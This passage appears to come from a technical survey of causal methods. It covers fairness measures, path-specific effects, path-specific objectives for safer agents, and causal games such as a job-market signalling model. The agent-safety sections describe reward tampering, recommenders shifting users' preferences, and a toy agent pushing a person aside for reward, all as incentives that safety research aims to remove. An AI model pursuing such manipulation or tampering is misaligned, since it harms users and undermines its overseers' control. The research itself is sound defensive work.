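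Ashurst and colleagues also define a version of their measure that isn't restricted to binary variables. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They prove that

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

The left side is how much more information the prediction contains about the attribute than the label does. The first term on the right is 0 if separation holds, and the second is 0 if sufficiency holds. So if the labels contain any information about the attribute, no predictor can satisfy sufficiency and also be independent of the attribute.

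Unlike ITV, this version can't distinguish the harmless model from the harmful one in the hiring example. It equals about 0.28 bits under both loss functions, because predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 reveal an applicant's degree as surely as predictions of 1 and 0. ITV is therefore the better measure when the size of the gap matters.

### How often the incentive appears

Most graphs admit positive ITV, so Ashurst and colleagues ran a simulation to see how many individual models have it. Using PyCID, a software library for influence diagrams, they generated 1,000 random six-node models whose graphs meet the general criterion and another 1,000 whose graphs meet the stricter criterion for P-admissible losses. They drew the probabilities at each node at random. ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first set under zero-one loss and in 16% of the second under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of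 nodes or the density of arrows made little difference.

They describe this as an incentive arising "a large proportion of the time". The result does show that the constructions in the proofs aren't rare exceptions. But about four in five of the models that met each criterion had an ITV of 0.01 or less, so meeting a criterion is weak evidence of a problem. The 0.01 cutoff is also low. Most people would probably consider the label gap in the hiring example negligible, and that gap is slightly larger than the cutoff.

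The percentages are weak evidence about real systems, because the models' probabilities were drawn at random. People choose admissions tests and hiring criteria deliberately, and the causes of social disadvantage tend to affect many variables in the same direction. Real models could therefore have positive ITV more or less often than the random ones. With data on both groups, measuring ITV directly is easier than estimating from the graph how likely it is to be positive.

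### Limited training and biased labels

The criteria apply to optimal predictors, but real models may be far from optimal. Recent work on *bias amplification* suggests that this suboptimality is also an important source of introduced unfairness.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) studies training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its total loss. If a minority supplies only a small share of the data, the adjustments mostly reflect the majority, and the model first approaches the best predictor for the majority alone. The best predictor for everyone is close by, but the loss changes so little between the two that the model moves towards it slowly. In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which the minority made up about 3%. After the model had fitted the majority, it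 needed an average of 469 more passes through the full data to reach the better predictor, although its parameters had to change by a total of only 0.6%. Developers often stop training after a few hundred passes.

A shortage of examples can also affect automated marking. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study models that mark answers to the California Science Test. They measure amplification by taking the gap in high marks between English language learners and other students in the model's marking, then subtracting the same gap in human marking. This is close to ITV, except that it takes account of which group is ahead. High-scoring answers by English language learners made up less than 1% of their data. They argue that a model trained on such data learns to associate high marks with the way other students write, and so gives some English language learners too little credit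 for correct answers.

Wang and colleagues generated more examples by using a language model to combine the content of other students' good answers with the writing patterns of English learners. They report that this reduced the bias about as much as adding real answers did, without making the marking worse overall. Telling the model which students are English learners, as the corollary recommends, might not have helped much, because it would still have had few of their good answers to learn from.

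Everything so far also treats the labels as an acceptable standard. If human markers gave English learners 5 points too few and a model copied them perfectly, its ITV would be 0. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, note that true labels are hard to obtain in hiring and university admissions, where models often learn from past evaluations that may have favoured some groups. They propose replacing a model's usual inputs with features based on criteria that experts consider relevant, so that the model has less opportunity to learn the evaluators' bias. They tested this on applications to a large master's programme and report that it reduces the effect of biased labels.

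Biased labels can also distort the measurement of a gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examines models that outline structures in medical images, using a set of labels biased by age and a more reliable set that it treats as the truth. The biased labels made a model's disadvantage for younger patients appear 40% larger than it was. Training a new model on them then amplified the disparity, even though the training data was balanced by age. An auditor with only the biased labels could not have separated the model's errors from the labels' errors. ITV would have the same limitation because its baseline is the gap in the labels.

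## Path-specific effects in fair prediction and in safe objectives

ITV compares the whole gap between groups in the predictions with the whole gap in the labels, regardless of what causes either gap. A path-specific effect, which Pearl defined in 2001, measures only the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen paths of the graph. Fairness researchers use it to separate acceptable influences of race or gender from unacceptable ones, and safety researchers use it to stop an agent from earning reward through parts of the world it should not exploit.

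### Changing some paths and not others

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, discuss hiring for construction work. A simplified version has two paths from an applicant's gender to the score that decides who gets the job. Men do better on average in a strength test, and the firm also simply prefers men:

gender → strength test → score

gender → score

To measure the effect along one path, choose a baseline value a₀ of the sensitive attribute and an alternative value a₁. Nilforoshan and colleagues give a procedure that works through the graph twice for each person, with the same exogenous values both times:

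1. Set the attribute to a₀ and compute every other variable.
2. Set the attribute to a₁ and compute every variable again. Inputs that arrive along a chosen path take their new values, and all other inputs keep their values from the first pass.

Write P for the set of chosen paths and V_P for the value of a variable V in the second pass. The path-specific effect is the average difference between the passes:

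PSE(V) = E(V_P) − E(V_{a₀})

Suppose a man gets 60 on the strength test and would have got 50 as a woman, and that the firm's score is the test result plus 3 points for men. His baseline score is 63. If only the path through the test changes, his score is 50 + 3 = 53, an effect of −10. If only the direct path changes, his score is 60, an effect of −3. If both change, his score is 50, and the total effect of −13 is the sum of the two separate effects. The separate effects may not sum to the total when one path's effect depends on the other.

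The second pass mixes two situations, as does the definition of an instrumental control incentive. An American federal appeals court asked a similar question in 1996, when it wrote that an employment discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser read this as a question about the direct effect, which is the effect of changing the employee's race while keeping their qualifications the same.

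Some mixtures are impossible to observe. In Nabi and Shpitser's full example, gender also affects how many children an applicant has, which affects both the test result and the hiring decision. Suppose an analyst wants to include the path from children straight to the decision but exclude the one through the test. The second pass then needs the number of children this applicant would have had as a woman for one arrow and as a man for the other. No experiment can give one person both numbers. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) uses the established name for this obstacle, a "recanting witness". The variable takes a different value on each path, like a witness who changes their story. An analyst can still calculate the effect by assuming particular functions, but data can't confirm the answer.

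### Blocking the unfair paths

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along paths that people consider unfair. The same path could be fair in one firm and unfair in another. For example, a strength test may be a reasonable basis for hiring builders but not accountants. After choosing the unfair paths, they fit a statistical model to the data while keeping the effect along those paths close to zero.

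They tried this on census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They counted gender's direct effect and any effect through marital status as unfair. In an unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status had been what they would be for a man. Keeping this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping gender from the inputs left accuracy at 82% but did not remove discrimination as they define it, because gender could still affect predictions through marital status.

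The constraint reduced accuracy less on the COMPAS data, from 67.8% to 66.4%, where they counted only the direct effect of race as unfair. They also estimated that being African-American rather than white would directly multiply the odds of a high-risk classification by 2.1 in their approximation of the commercial tool. The tool doesn't use race, so this effect probably runs through inputs such as family history and social status, and counts as direct only because their diagram omits those inputs.

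Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, objected that the constrained method discards too much information, because it scores a new person by averaging over every value that the variables on unfair paths might have taken. Suppose an examiner marks every woman 10 points too low on a test, so that women average 50 and men 60. Averaging ignores the fact that a woman who scored 58 was 8 points above the average for women. Chiappa and Gillam would instead correct her score to 68 and use it. Their method infers from the data what is particular to the person, then recomputes the variables with gender set to a baseline along the unfair arrows only.

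The correction depends on knowing how the bias works. If the examiner marked older women down more than younger ones and the model assumed a flat 10-point deduction, the model would attribute the unmodelled part of the bias to a difference in ability. Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a penalty during training that pushes the inferred personal factors towards the same distribution for men and women. On the census data, their corrected predictions were 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps and 79.4% after 15,000, compared with about 83% for the uncorrected ones. After 20,000 steps accuracy fell to 74%, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier (one that ignores the inputs), and the earlier method reached only 72%.

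Later work has mostly changed how to calculate the best constrained predictor, not how to choose the paths. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) still leaves that choice to ethical standards and context.

### A fair path that carries an unfair effect

Ashurst and colleagues show that labelling the paths can mislead an auditor who looks only at a model's outputs. In their example, reviewers score job applicants, and a model learns to predict the scores from each applicant's degree, without seeing gender. The reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points each, but unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. Four in five mathematicians are men, and four in five statisticians are women.

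If there are equal numbers of applicants from each degree and the loss is squared error, the best prediction is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 for a mathematician and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 for a statistician.

| | Share of applicants | Reviewers' score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with maths degrees | 40% | 6 | 5.6 |
| Women with maths degrees | 10% | 4 | 5.6 |
| Men with statistics degrees | 10% | 6 | 4.4 |
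| Women with statistics degrees | 40% | 4 | 4.4 |

The model gives statisticians lower scores only because most of them are women. Gender affects the prediction only through degree (gender → degree → prediction), and degree is a reasonable thing to consider, so an auditor might call this path fair and approve the model.

Comparing the path-specific effects reveals the problem. Take men as the baseline. In the predictions, changing gender along the path through degree reduces the average from 5.36 to 4.64, an effect of size 0.72. In the labels, the same change alters some people's degrees but leaves the reviewers' bonus for men in place, so everyone still gets 6 and the effect is 0. Ashurst and colleagues call the difference between the two sizes the *path-specific introduced effect* (PSIE):

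PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

Here it is 0.72. The reviewers' scores differ by 2 points between men and women and the predictions by only 0.72, so ITV is −1.28 and would not have revealed a problem. The model has narrowed the overall gap, but it penalizes statisticians, which the reviewers did not do.

The labels in this example are unfair, but the effect can also arise when they are fair. Suppose the reviewers reward coding experience instead of gender, and this experience matters for the job and is more common among men than women. If the degree is still the model's only input, the model will use it as a proxy for coding experience and can penalise statisticians as before.

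### When training rewards an introduced effect

A graph admits an incentive for positive PSIE if and only if at least one of the chosen paths has the form

sensitive attribute → … → requisite observation → prediction

Without such a path, an optimal predictor that uses only requisite observations shows no effect along the chosen paths. PSIE is at most the size of the effect in the predictions, so this predictor's PSIE can't be positive. For the converse, Ashurst and colleagues adapt the models they built for ITV.

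When the chosen paths include every directed path from the attribute to the prediction, this condition is the same as the one for a response incentive, and most realistic graphs will meet it. The degree example shows that the effect can occur even with squared error. Ashurst and colleagues leave open whether a stricter criterion holds for P-admissible losses in general.

Measuring PSIE is also harder than measuring ITV, because a path-specific effect usually requires the causal graph and sometimes the exact functions as well.

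### How blocking one path can load another

Ashurst and colleagues warn that a method that suppresses the effect along an unfair path may transfer it to a path that everyone considers fair. This can happen in the degree example, where a model given gender as well as degree learns the reviewers' rule exactly and predicts 6 for men and 4 for women, whatever their degree. An engineer might then want to block the direct path from gender to the prediction.

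One way to remove the direct effect is to refit the model with that effect constrained to zero. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a simple linear model this means dropping the sensitive attribute from the regression. The refitted model predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians, and its coefficient on degree now includes part of the direct effect.

The other way is to keep the model trained with gender and change only the gender value it receives when making a prediction. Chiappa and Gillam did this with Berkeley admissions data after adding a direct bias against women. Because the bias helped men as well as harming women, they averaged over both sexes instead of treating either as the baseline. In the degree example, averaging gives everyone 5, which is what the reviewers thought both degrees were worth. The effect of gender doesn't shift onto degree, because the model had already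 learned that degree made no difference.

Ashurst and colleagues say that methods of this second kind might still carry some risk. One source of risk is the modelling error that Chiappa and Gillam tried to control, since a model that misestimates the direct effect will attribute the rest to something else. These methods also require data on the sensitive attribute, which developers may not have or may not be allowed to use.

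### Leaving part of the world out of the objective

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt applied path-specific effects to agents in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They focused on what they call *delicate* state, a part of the environment that is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers can't easily write a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate actions can easily do harm through it.

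A user's political beliefs are delicate because there may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs for a designer to reward. A share price may be delicate because the law can forbid a trader from deliberately influencing it. The program that computes an agent's reward is also delicate. A designer could penalize the agent for tampering with it, but the program might no longer apply the penalty after the agent has modified it.

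Farquhar and colleagues don't try to reward the right beliefs or the right share price. Their objective counts the effect of an action on reward except for what travels through the delicate state. To evaluate an action, the designer

1. chooses a default action, and a policy for the agent's later actions,
2. forecasts how the delicate state Z would develop after the default action, and
3. calculates the reward that the candidate action would earn if Z followed that forecast.

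The agent picks the action that maximises E[U_{Z_ā}], where ā is the default action, Z responds to ā, and everything else responds to the action under consideration. This objective differs from the path-specific effect only by the expected reward of the default action, which is the same for every candidate action. The forecast of Z under ā must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's choice. The diagram of the objective then has no path from the action through Z to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

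The forecast can come from simulating a trusted default policy, from a rule about how the state normally changes, or from assuming that the state stays the same. The recommender that Everitt and colleagues redesigned, which is rewarded for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions, makes the last assumption. So does the agent that plans as if its current reward function will not change. Farquhar and colleagues present both designs as special cases of their objective.

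### The ice cream and the recommender

In a small test environment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates every plan as though the person will stay put. Under that assumption, the short way earns nothing even if the agent pushes the person, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way because its forecast now starts with the path already clear.

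Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushes the person by accident. For comparison, they calculated each agent's score with 11 points deducted for a push, a penalty that none of the agents was trained on.

| | Behaviour | Average reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
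| Path-specific objective | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, 10% random actions | Takes the short way if the person has fallen in | 1.43 | 0.9 |

They regard the flexibility as an advantage, since refusing the short way after an accident would help nobody. The objective removes a motive for harm, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid the accident or to pull the person out.

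The larger experiment uses a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately build. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three forecasting methods slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

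Preferences still drifted, and even completely random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them faster, because a system that predicts well keeps showing people the same topics. The experiment supports the modest claim that removing the incentive reduces the influence. Nobody could say how much drift would be acceptable, since the method is meant for cases where the designers can't specify what users' preferences should be.

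### What the objective leaves unprotected

Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare this with computer systems that make users type a phrase before deleting their files, which prevents accidents but not deliberate damage. Their objective suits environments like these, where accidental harm is rare.

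Farquhar and colleagues give no method for proving that a state is stable, and note that earlier proposals, including those for reward tampering, implicitly assumed stability too. Political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions. But if the articles that most interest a user would also radicalise them, a system whose objective does not reward radicalisation would still choose those articles. Farquhar and colleagues call such results "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work.

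The objective is also difficult to calculate. In the recommender, an article affects a user's loyalty, and loyalty affects the number of clicks and, through further visits, the user's preferences. The calculation must use the loyalty produced by the real article when counting clicks, but the loyalty produced by the default article when forecasting preferences. This is the recanting witness problem again, so experiments can't identify the effect over more than one time step. A simulator can calculate it, and approximations may be possible without one. The designer also has to draw a causal graph, observe at least part of the delicate state, and decide which parts of the world count as delicate. That last decision is an ethical one, like deciding which paths are fair.

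### Did the idea come from fairness?

The published record doesn't support the idea that safety researchers borrowed the method from fairness research, despite the resemblance. Farquhar and colleagues cite no work on fairness, and they take the definition from Pearl's 2001 paper, as Nabi and Shpitser did. They cite a paper that Nabi and Shpitser wrote with Phyllis Kanki, but it is about choosing medical treatments. They also generalise a 2016 forum post by Jessica Taylor about maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel, and that post appeared before *Fair Inference on Outcomes*.

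Carey and Everitt knew the fairness work by 2022, because they also co-wrote the Ashurst et al. paper, which cites it. The fairness work may have influenced them informally. Judging by the citations, though, the two fields adopted the same tool from causal inference separately.

### Whether effects can move in a safety objective

Neither 2022 paper addresses whether the warning about moved effects applies to agents. The definitions suggest that it does when the agent's reward comes from a model learned from data, but this is an inference, not a published result.

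Suppose a recommender can show articles that teach users facts about a diet and also make many of them keen on it. Keen users click 6 times a week and others 4, whether or not they know the facts. The designers treat keenness as delicate. In their records, 80% of the users who know the facts are keen, compared with 20% of the rest. A click model that is given what users know but not how keen they are predicts 5.6 clicks a week for those who know the facts and 4.4 for the others.

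These are the numbers from the degree example, and they arise in the same way. The system now predicts a gain of 1.2 clicks from teaching someone about the diet, although knowing the facts adds no clicks. Keenness no longer appears in the objective, but its effect is now attributed to knowledge, which the designers consider harmless, so the system still shows the articles that make people keen.

The remedy also works here. If the click model receives both variables, it can learn that only keenness affects clicks. Holding keenness at its forecast value then leaves no reward for diet articles. But this requires a way to observe keenness, and records of users who know the facts without being keen. In Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game, the corresponding records don't exist.

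The recommender experiment could not have revealed this problem, because the simulator supplied users' true preferences and no model had to infer them. It does address a simpler concern, that an agent prevented from earning reward in one way will make more use of the others. Loyalty changed at about the same rate with the new objective as without it.

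## Causal games: diagrams with several agents

A causal influence diagram has one agent, and an intervention in it leaves the agent's policy unchanged. With several agents this assumption often fails, because each agent chooses its policy with the others in mind. If a government sent everyone to university, employers might stop treating a degree as a sign of ability, and the effect on graduates would depend partly on whether employers did so.

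Some results about single agents also fail when there are several. An extra observation can never lower the utility that a lone agent can attain, since the agent can ignore it. But Hammond, Fox and colleagues point out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) that the value of information can be negative when other agents know about the observation. For instance, if a trader is known to have inside information, others may refuse to trade with them.

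Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in a 2003 paper. In their *multi-agent influence diagrams*, each decision node and utility node belongs to a particular agent. Koller and Milch wanted a compact way to represent and solve games, so they did not require the arrows between ordinary variables to be causal. Hammond and colleagues add this requirement and call the result a *causal game*.

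### The job market game

The standard example comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal to employers. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) use a simple version in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has data on whether the worker went, but not on their temperament, and decides whether to offer them a job.

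A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker. Its payoff is 0 if it rejects a lazy worker. Suppose half of all workers are hard workers.

The diagram has five nodes and seven arrows:

| Node | Type | Arrows come from |
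|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Ordinary variable | None |
| University | Worker's decision | Temperament |
| Job offer | Firm's decision | University |
| Worker's payoff | Worker's utility | Temperament, university, job offer |
| Firm's payoff | Firm's utility | Temperament, job offer |

There is no arrow from temperament to job offer because the firm can't observe temperament.

A decision rule gives the probability of each choice for everything the agent might observe. An agent's policy consists of its decision rules, and a *policy profile* contains one policy for each agent. A policy is a *best response* if the agent could not get a higher expected utility by switching to another policy while everyone else kept theirs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a policy profile in which every policy is a best response. In symbols, write πᵢ for agent i's policy and π₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The profile is a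 Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

E[Uᵢ | πᵢ, π₋ᵢ] ≥ E[Uᵢ | πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ]

One way to find an equilibrium is to guess the firm's rule and check it. Suppose the firm hires graduates and rejects everyone else. A hard-working worker then gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university, and a lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3. Either would get 0 by not going, so both go.

Since everyone goes to university, the firm knows that a graduate is hard-working with probability 0.5. Hiring graduates earns it an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and rejecting them earns it −0.5, so it should hire them. It never meets a worker without a degree, so its rule for such workers doesn't affect its expected payoff. Neither side can gain by changing its policy, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Workers get an average payoff of 3.5, and they all pay for degrees that give the firm no information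 about who is hard-working.

Hammond and colleagues list two other kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody goes to university and the firm hires every non-graduate, so workers get 5. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates can be anything. In the other, lazy workers don't go and hard-working ones go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of non-graduates, so a hard-working worker gets 4 whether or not they go. The firm averages 0.5 in every equilibrium, so which one they reach matters only to the worker.

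A game can also have no equilibrium of this kind. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise over complete plans. But agents in a causal game normally randomise separately at each decision, so an agent that forgets what it did or saw earlier may be unable to coordinate its choices. This can't happen in the job market game, because each agent decides only once.

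### The mechanised graph

Workers go to university because of the firm's hiring rule, but the diagram's seven arrows don't show this influence. The rule is not a node, and no arrow runs from the job offer to university.

Hammond and colleagues build a *mechanised graph*, which gives every variable an extra parent. A decision's extra parent is the agent's decision rule. Any other variable's extra parent is the distribution that determines its value, which for a payoff node is the payoff function. The graph also has an arrow from an extra parent to a decision rule wherever changing that parent could alter the agent's best responses while the other extra parents stay the same.

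A *reachability* test shows where these arrows belong. Begin with each new node connected only to its own variable. A new node can affect the best rule for a decision if it is d-connected to

- the agent's utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and its observations, or
- the observations themselves, given nothing.

The condition about utilities concerns what the agent should choose after each observation. The condition about observations is needed because an agent loses nothing by responding badly to an observation it never makes. If a change makes that observation possible, rules that respond badly to it stop being best responses.

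Take the question of whether the firm's best rule can depend on the worker's rule. The firm's decision is the job offer and its observation is university, so both are known. Consider this path:

worker's rule → university ← temperament → firm's payoff

The path is open at University because it is a collider and is known, and at Temperament because it is the middle of a fork and is unknown. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule. The arrow makes sense because what a degree reveals about temperament depends on which workers choose to get one.

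For the opposite direction, the known variables are university and temperament. The path firm's rule → job offer → worker's payoff is a chain with an unknown middle, so it is open, and there is an arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's rule. The two arrows form a cycle:

worker's rule → firm's rule → worker's rule

Unlike the original diagram, the mechanised graph can contain a cycle, because each agent may choose its rule in response to the other's. An equilibrium is a pair of rules in which each is a best response to the other, and a game may have several.

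Running the test on every pair gives these results:

| Change | Can it alter the worker's best rule? | Can it alter the firm's best rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard-working workers | Yes | Yes |
| Worker's payoff function | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoff function | No | Yes |
| Worker's rule | | Yes |
| Firm's rule | Yes | |

The firm's payoff function has no arrow to the worker's rule because a worker who knows the firm's hiring rule doesn't need to know the payoffs behind it. A change in those payoffs can still affect the worker indirectly, by changing the firm's rule.

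The arrow from the share of hard-working workers to the worker's rule matters only in extreme cases. Workers know their own temperament, so they don't normally care how common it is. But if there are no lazy workers, any rule for what lazy workers do is a best response. Koller and Milch's earlier test used only the condition about utilities, so it would leave this arrow out.

Hammond and colleagues prove that their test is sound and complete if agents play best responses. A modeller can instead assume, for example, that agents settle for a policy close enough to the best one, but would then need to work out a suitable test.

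An ordinary causal model is not enough for a game because it usually assumes that one can change how a single variable is determined without changing how the others are. In a game, changing the firm's rule may lead the worker to adopt a different one. The arrows between rules represent this dependence.

### Interventions before and after agents choose

In one of the equilibria above, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone who stays away but would reject any graduate. Workers get 5. What would they get if someone forced them all to go to university?

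If the firm has already fixed its rule, it rejects all the workers. University lowers the payoff by 1 for half of them and by 2 for the other half, so their average payoff is −1.5. This intervention, which Hammond and colleagues call *post-policy*, sets the university node and leaves both agents' rules unchanged.

Now suppose the firm finds out before it chooses its rule. It knows that half the graduates will be hard-working, so it hires them, and workers average 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. This is a *pre-policy* intervention, which sets the worker's rule in the mechanised graph and changes the firm's rule in response. The difference between −1.5 and 3.5 comes entirely from what the firm knows when it chooses its rule, since the worker moves first in both cases.

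The post-policy answer also depends on which equilibrium the agents were in. If nobody was going to university, the firm might have planned to hire any proportion of graduates, so the answer could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of this range. In the other equilibria the firm hires all graduates, and the answer is 3.5. The pre-policy answer is always 3.5. In general, a question about a causal game has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium, and an analyst can report their range or check whether a claim holds for all of them.

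Observing a choice still differs from forcing it. In the equilibrium where only hard-working workers go to university, observed graduates have an average payoff of 4. Forcing everyone to go lowers the average to 3.5, because half of the graduates are then lazy, and getting a degree reduces their payoff more.

As another example, suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. A firm that knows about the lottery learns nothing from a degree, so it hires everyone, and workers average 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know and continues to hire only graduates, the other half are left without jobs and the average is 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75.

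Pre-policy and post-policy interventions sometimes have the same effect. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a country that tries to deter an adversary with either explicit or vague warnings. The country is equally likely to be militarily strong or weak. In one equilibrium, it sends explicit warnings only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the country is weak, whatever the warning says. The country's payoff is 1 if it is strong and −1 if it is weak and attacked.

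The payoff is therefore 1 when the country chooses to send an explicit warning. If allies force it to always send one, the average payoff falls to 0, because the adversary still attacks when the country is weak. Vonk and colleagues treat this as a post-policy intervention and don't consider pre-policy ones, but the result would be the same if the adversary knew about the intervention in advance. The adversary bases its decision on the country's strength, which it doesn't have to infer from the warning, whereas the firm can learn about temperament only from education.

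One agent may know about an intervention that another doesn't. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, the worker has another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, and the firm has new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed. They first solve the game as it appears to the agents who know about the fewest changes and fix those agents' rules. Then they apply the next changes and repeat the process for the agents who know about them. Two special cases are fully pre-policy interventions, which every agent knows about, and fully post-policy interventions, which no agent knows about.

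Counterfactual questions raise a further problem. Suppose we know that a worker stayed away from university, and ask what they would have got if the firm had expected everyone to go. The observation is evidence about which equilibrium the agents were in, but it isn't clear how much of that evidence applies once the agents choose again. Hammond and colleagues consider either recomputing every agent's rule from scratch or keeping any rule that the intervention could not have affected. They mostly recompute every rule because it is simpler, although they acknowledge that this can discard useful evidence.

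### Incentives when other agents adapt

The graphical criteria for response incentives and instrumental control incentives cover one agent making one decision. An analyst can still apply them to a causal game by treating the other agents' choices as fixed.

Hammond and colleagues do this for an *assistance game*, a proposal for safe AI in which a human and a robot share the same rewards but only the human observes them. The robot has to learn what the human wants from what the human does. Suppose the human has just acted and the robot has one decision left. The graph contains the path

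human's preferences → human's action → robot's action

and the human's action is a requisite observation. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on the human's preferences, which is what the designers of such a robot would hope for.

This analysis leaves out the strategic part of the game. A human who knows how the robot interprets their actions may act differently, perhaps by exaggerating to make a preference clear, and the robot should then interpret the action differently. The single-agent criterion can't represent this because it takes the human's action as given. Hammond and colleagues say their priority for future work is extending incentive criteria to several agents, which they warn is "by no means trivial".

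### Comparison with a game tree

Game theorists usually represent a game with successive moves as a tree, called the *extensive form*. In the job market game, the tree starts with a chance node for temperament. It branches for the worker's choice and again for the firm's, and ends in eight leaves that each give two payoffs. The tree has 15 nodes, compared with five in the causal game. Dotted lines connect the nodes that the firm can't tell apart.

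A game tree needs a separate branch for every possible history, so each additional yes-or-no variable can double its size. The same variable adds only one node to a causal game. The causal game must also store probabilities for each node, and a node with many parents may need a lot of them. But Hammond and colleagues note that a causal game never has to take more space than the tree, and can take exponentially less.

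The graph also makes some facts easier to see than the tree does. It has no arrow from university to the firm's payoff, so the firm cares about education only as evidence of temperament. A reader of the tree would have to compare the payoffs at the leaves to discover this. The tree also has a separate node for the worker's choice under each temperament, and nothing in it indicates that "send everyone to university" should change both. Nor does the tree have a counterpart to the arrows between decision rules.

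These arrows can reduce the work of solving a game. Suppose the firm is filling a different job, for which a degree matters and temperament doesn't. The firm's payoff now depends only on whether the worker went to university and whether the firm offers them the job. The firm can decide whether to hire graduates and non-graduates without considering why anyone went to university, so an analyst can solve the firm's decision first and then the worker's.

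A part of a game that can be solved separately like this is called a *subgame*. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the agents also play best responses in every subgame that could arise, which rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out. The tree for the new vacancy has the same shape as before, and it has no smaller subgames because the firm still can't tell which temperament branch it is on. The graph has several smaller subgames, so subgame perfection can rule out threats in the graph that it would allow in the tree.

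Hammond and colleagues compared how long it takes to find an equilibrium using the graph and using the tree, on a game designed to have many subgames. Every player places a coin heads or tails up. One player scores only if all the coins show heads. The others are in pairs, and in each pair one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In the graph, each pair forms a subgame in which both players should choose at random, but in the tree all the players have to be analysed together. For nine players, finding an equilibrium took about a thousand times longer with the tree than with the graph.

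The savings disappear when there are no smaller subgames. The original job market game has none, because the two rules form a cycle and neither can be solved without the other. Computing even an approximate equilibrium is hard in general, whatever the representation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their method for answering questions about interventions is also intractable in general and will be practical only if the graph is simple enough and there are few agents and actions.

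Trees are a better choice for some games. If one move ends the game and another leads to several more rounds, a tree shows this immediately, while a causal game has to include the later decisions in both cases. Trees also suit situations where sometimes A depends on B and sometimes B depends on A. Game theorists have studied trees for much longer and defined more kinds of equilibrium for them.

Vonk and colleagues wrote in 2025 that practical applications of causal games remained limited despite progress in theory. They cite studies in which researchers avoided causal models and game theory because both were hard to understand and implement. They expect the combination to be harder still.

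## Mechanism design with causal games

Game theorists usually take the rules of a game as given and work out how people will play it. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome, such as selling a painting to the person who values it most, and looks for rules that would produce it. The main difficulty is private information. Only the bidders know what the painting is worth to them, and they may have reason to lie about it.

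### Auctions and honest bids

A second-price auction gives bidders no reason to lie about what an item is worth to them. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann is bidding on a painting that is worth £100 to her. If the highest rival bid is £80, she wins by bidding £100 and pays £80, and any other winning bid would cost her the same. If the highest rival bid is £120, she could win only by bidding more, and would then pay £120 for something worth £100 to her. Whatever the others bid, Ann can't do better than bid £100. The economist William Vickrey published this analysis in 1961.

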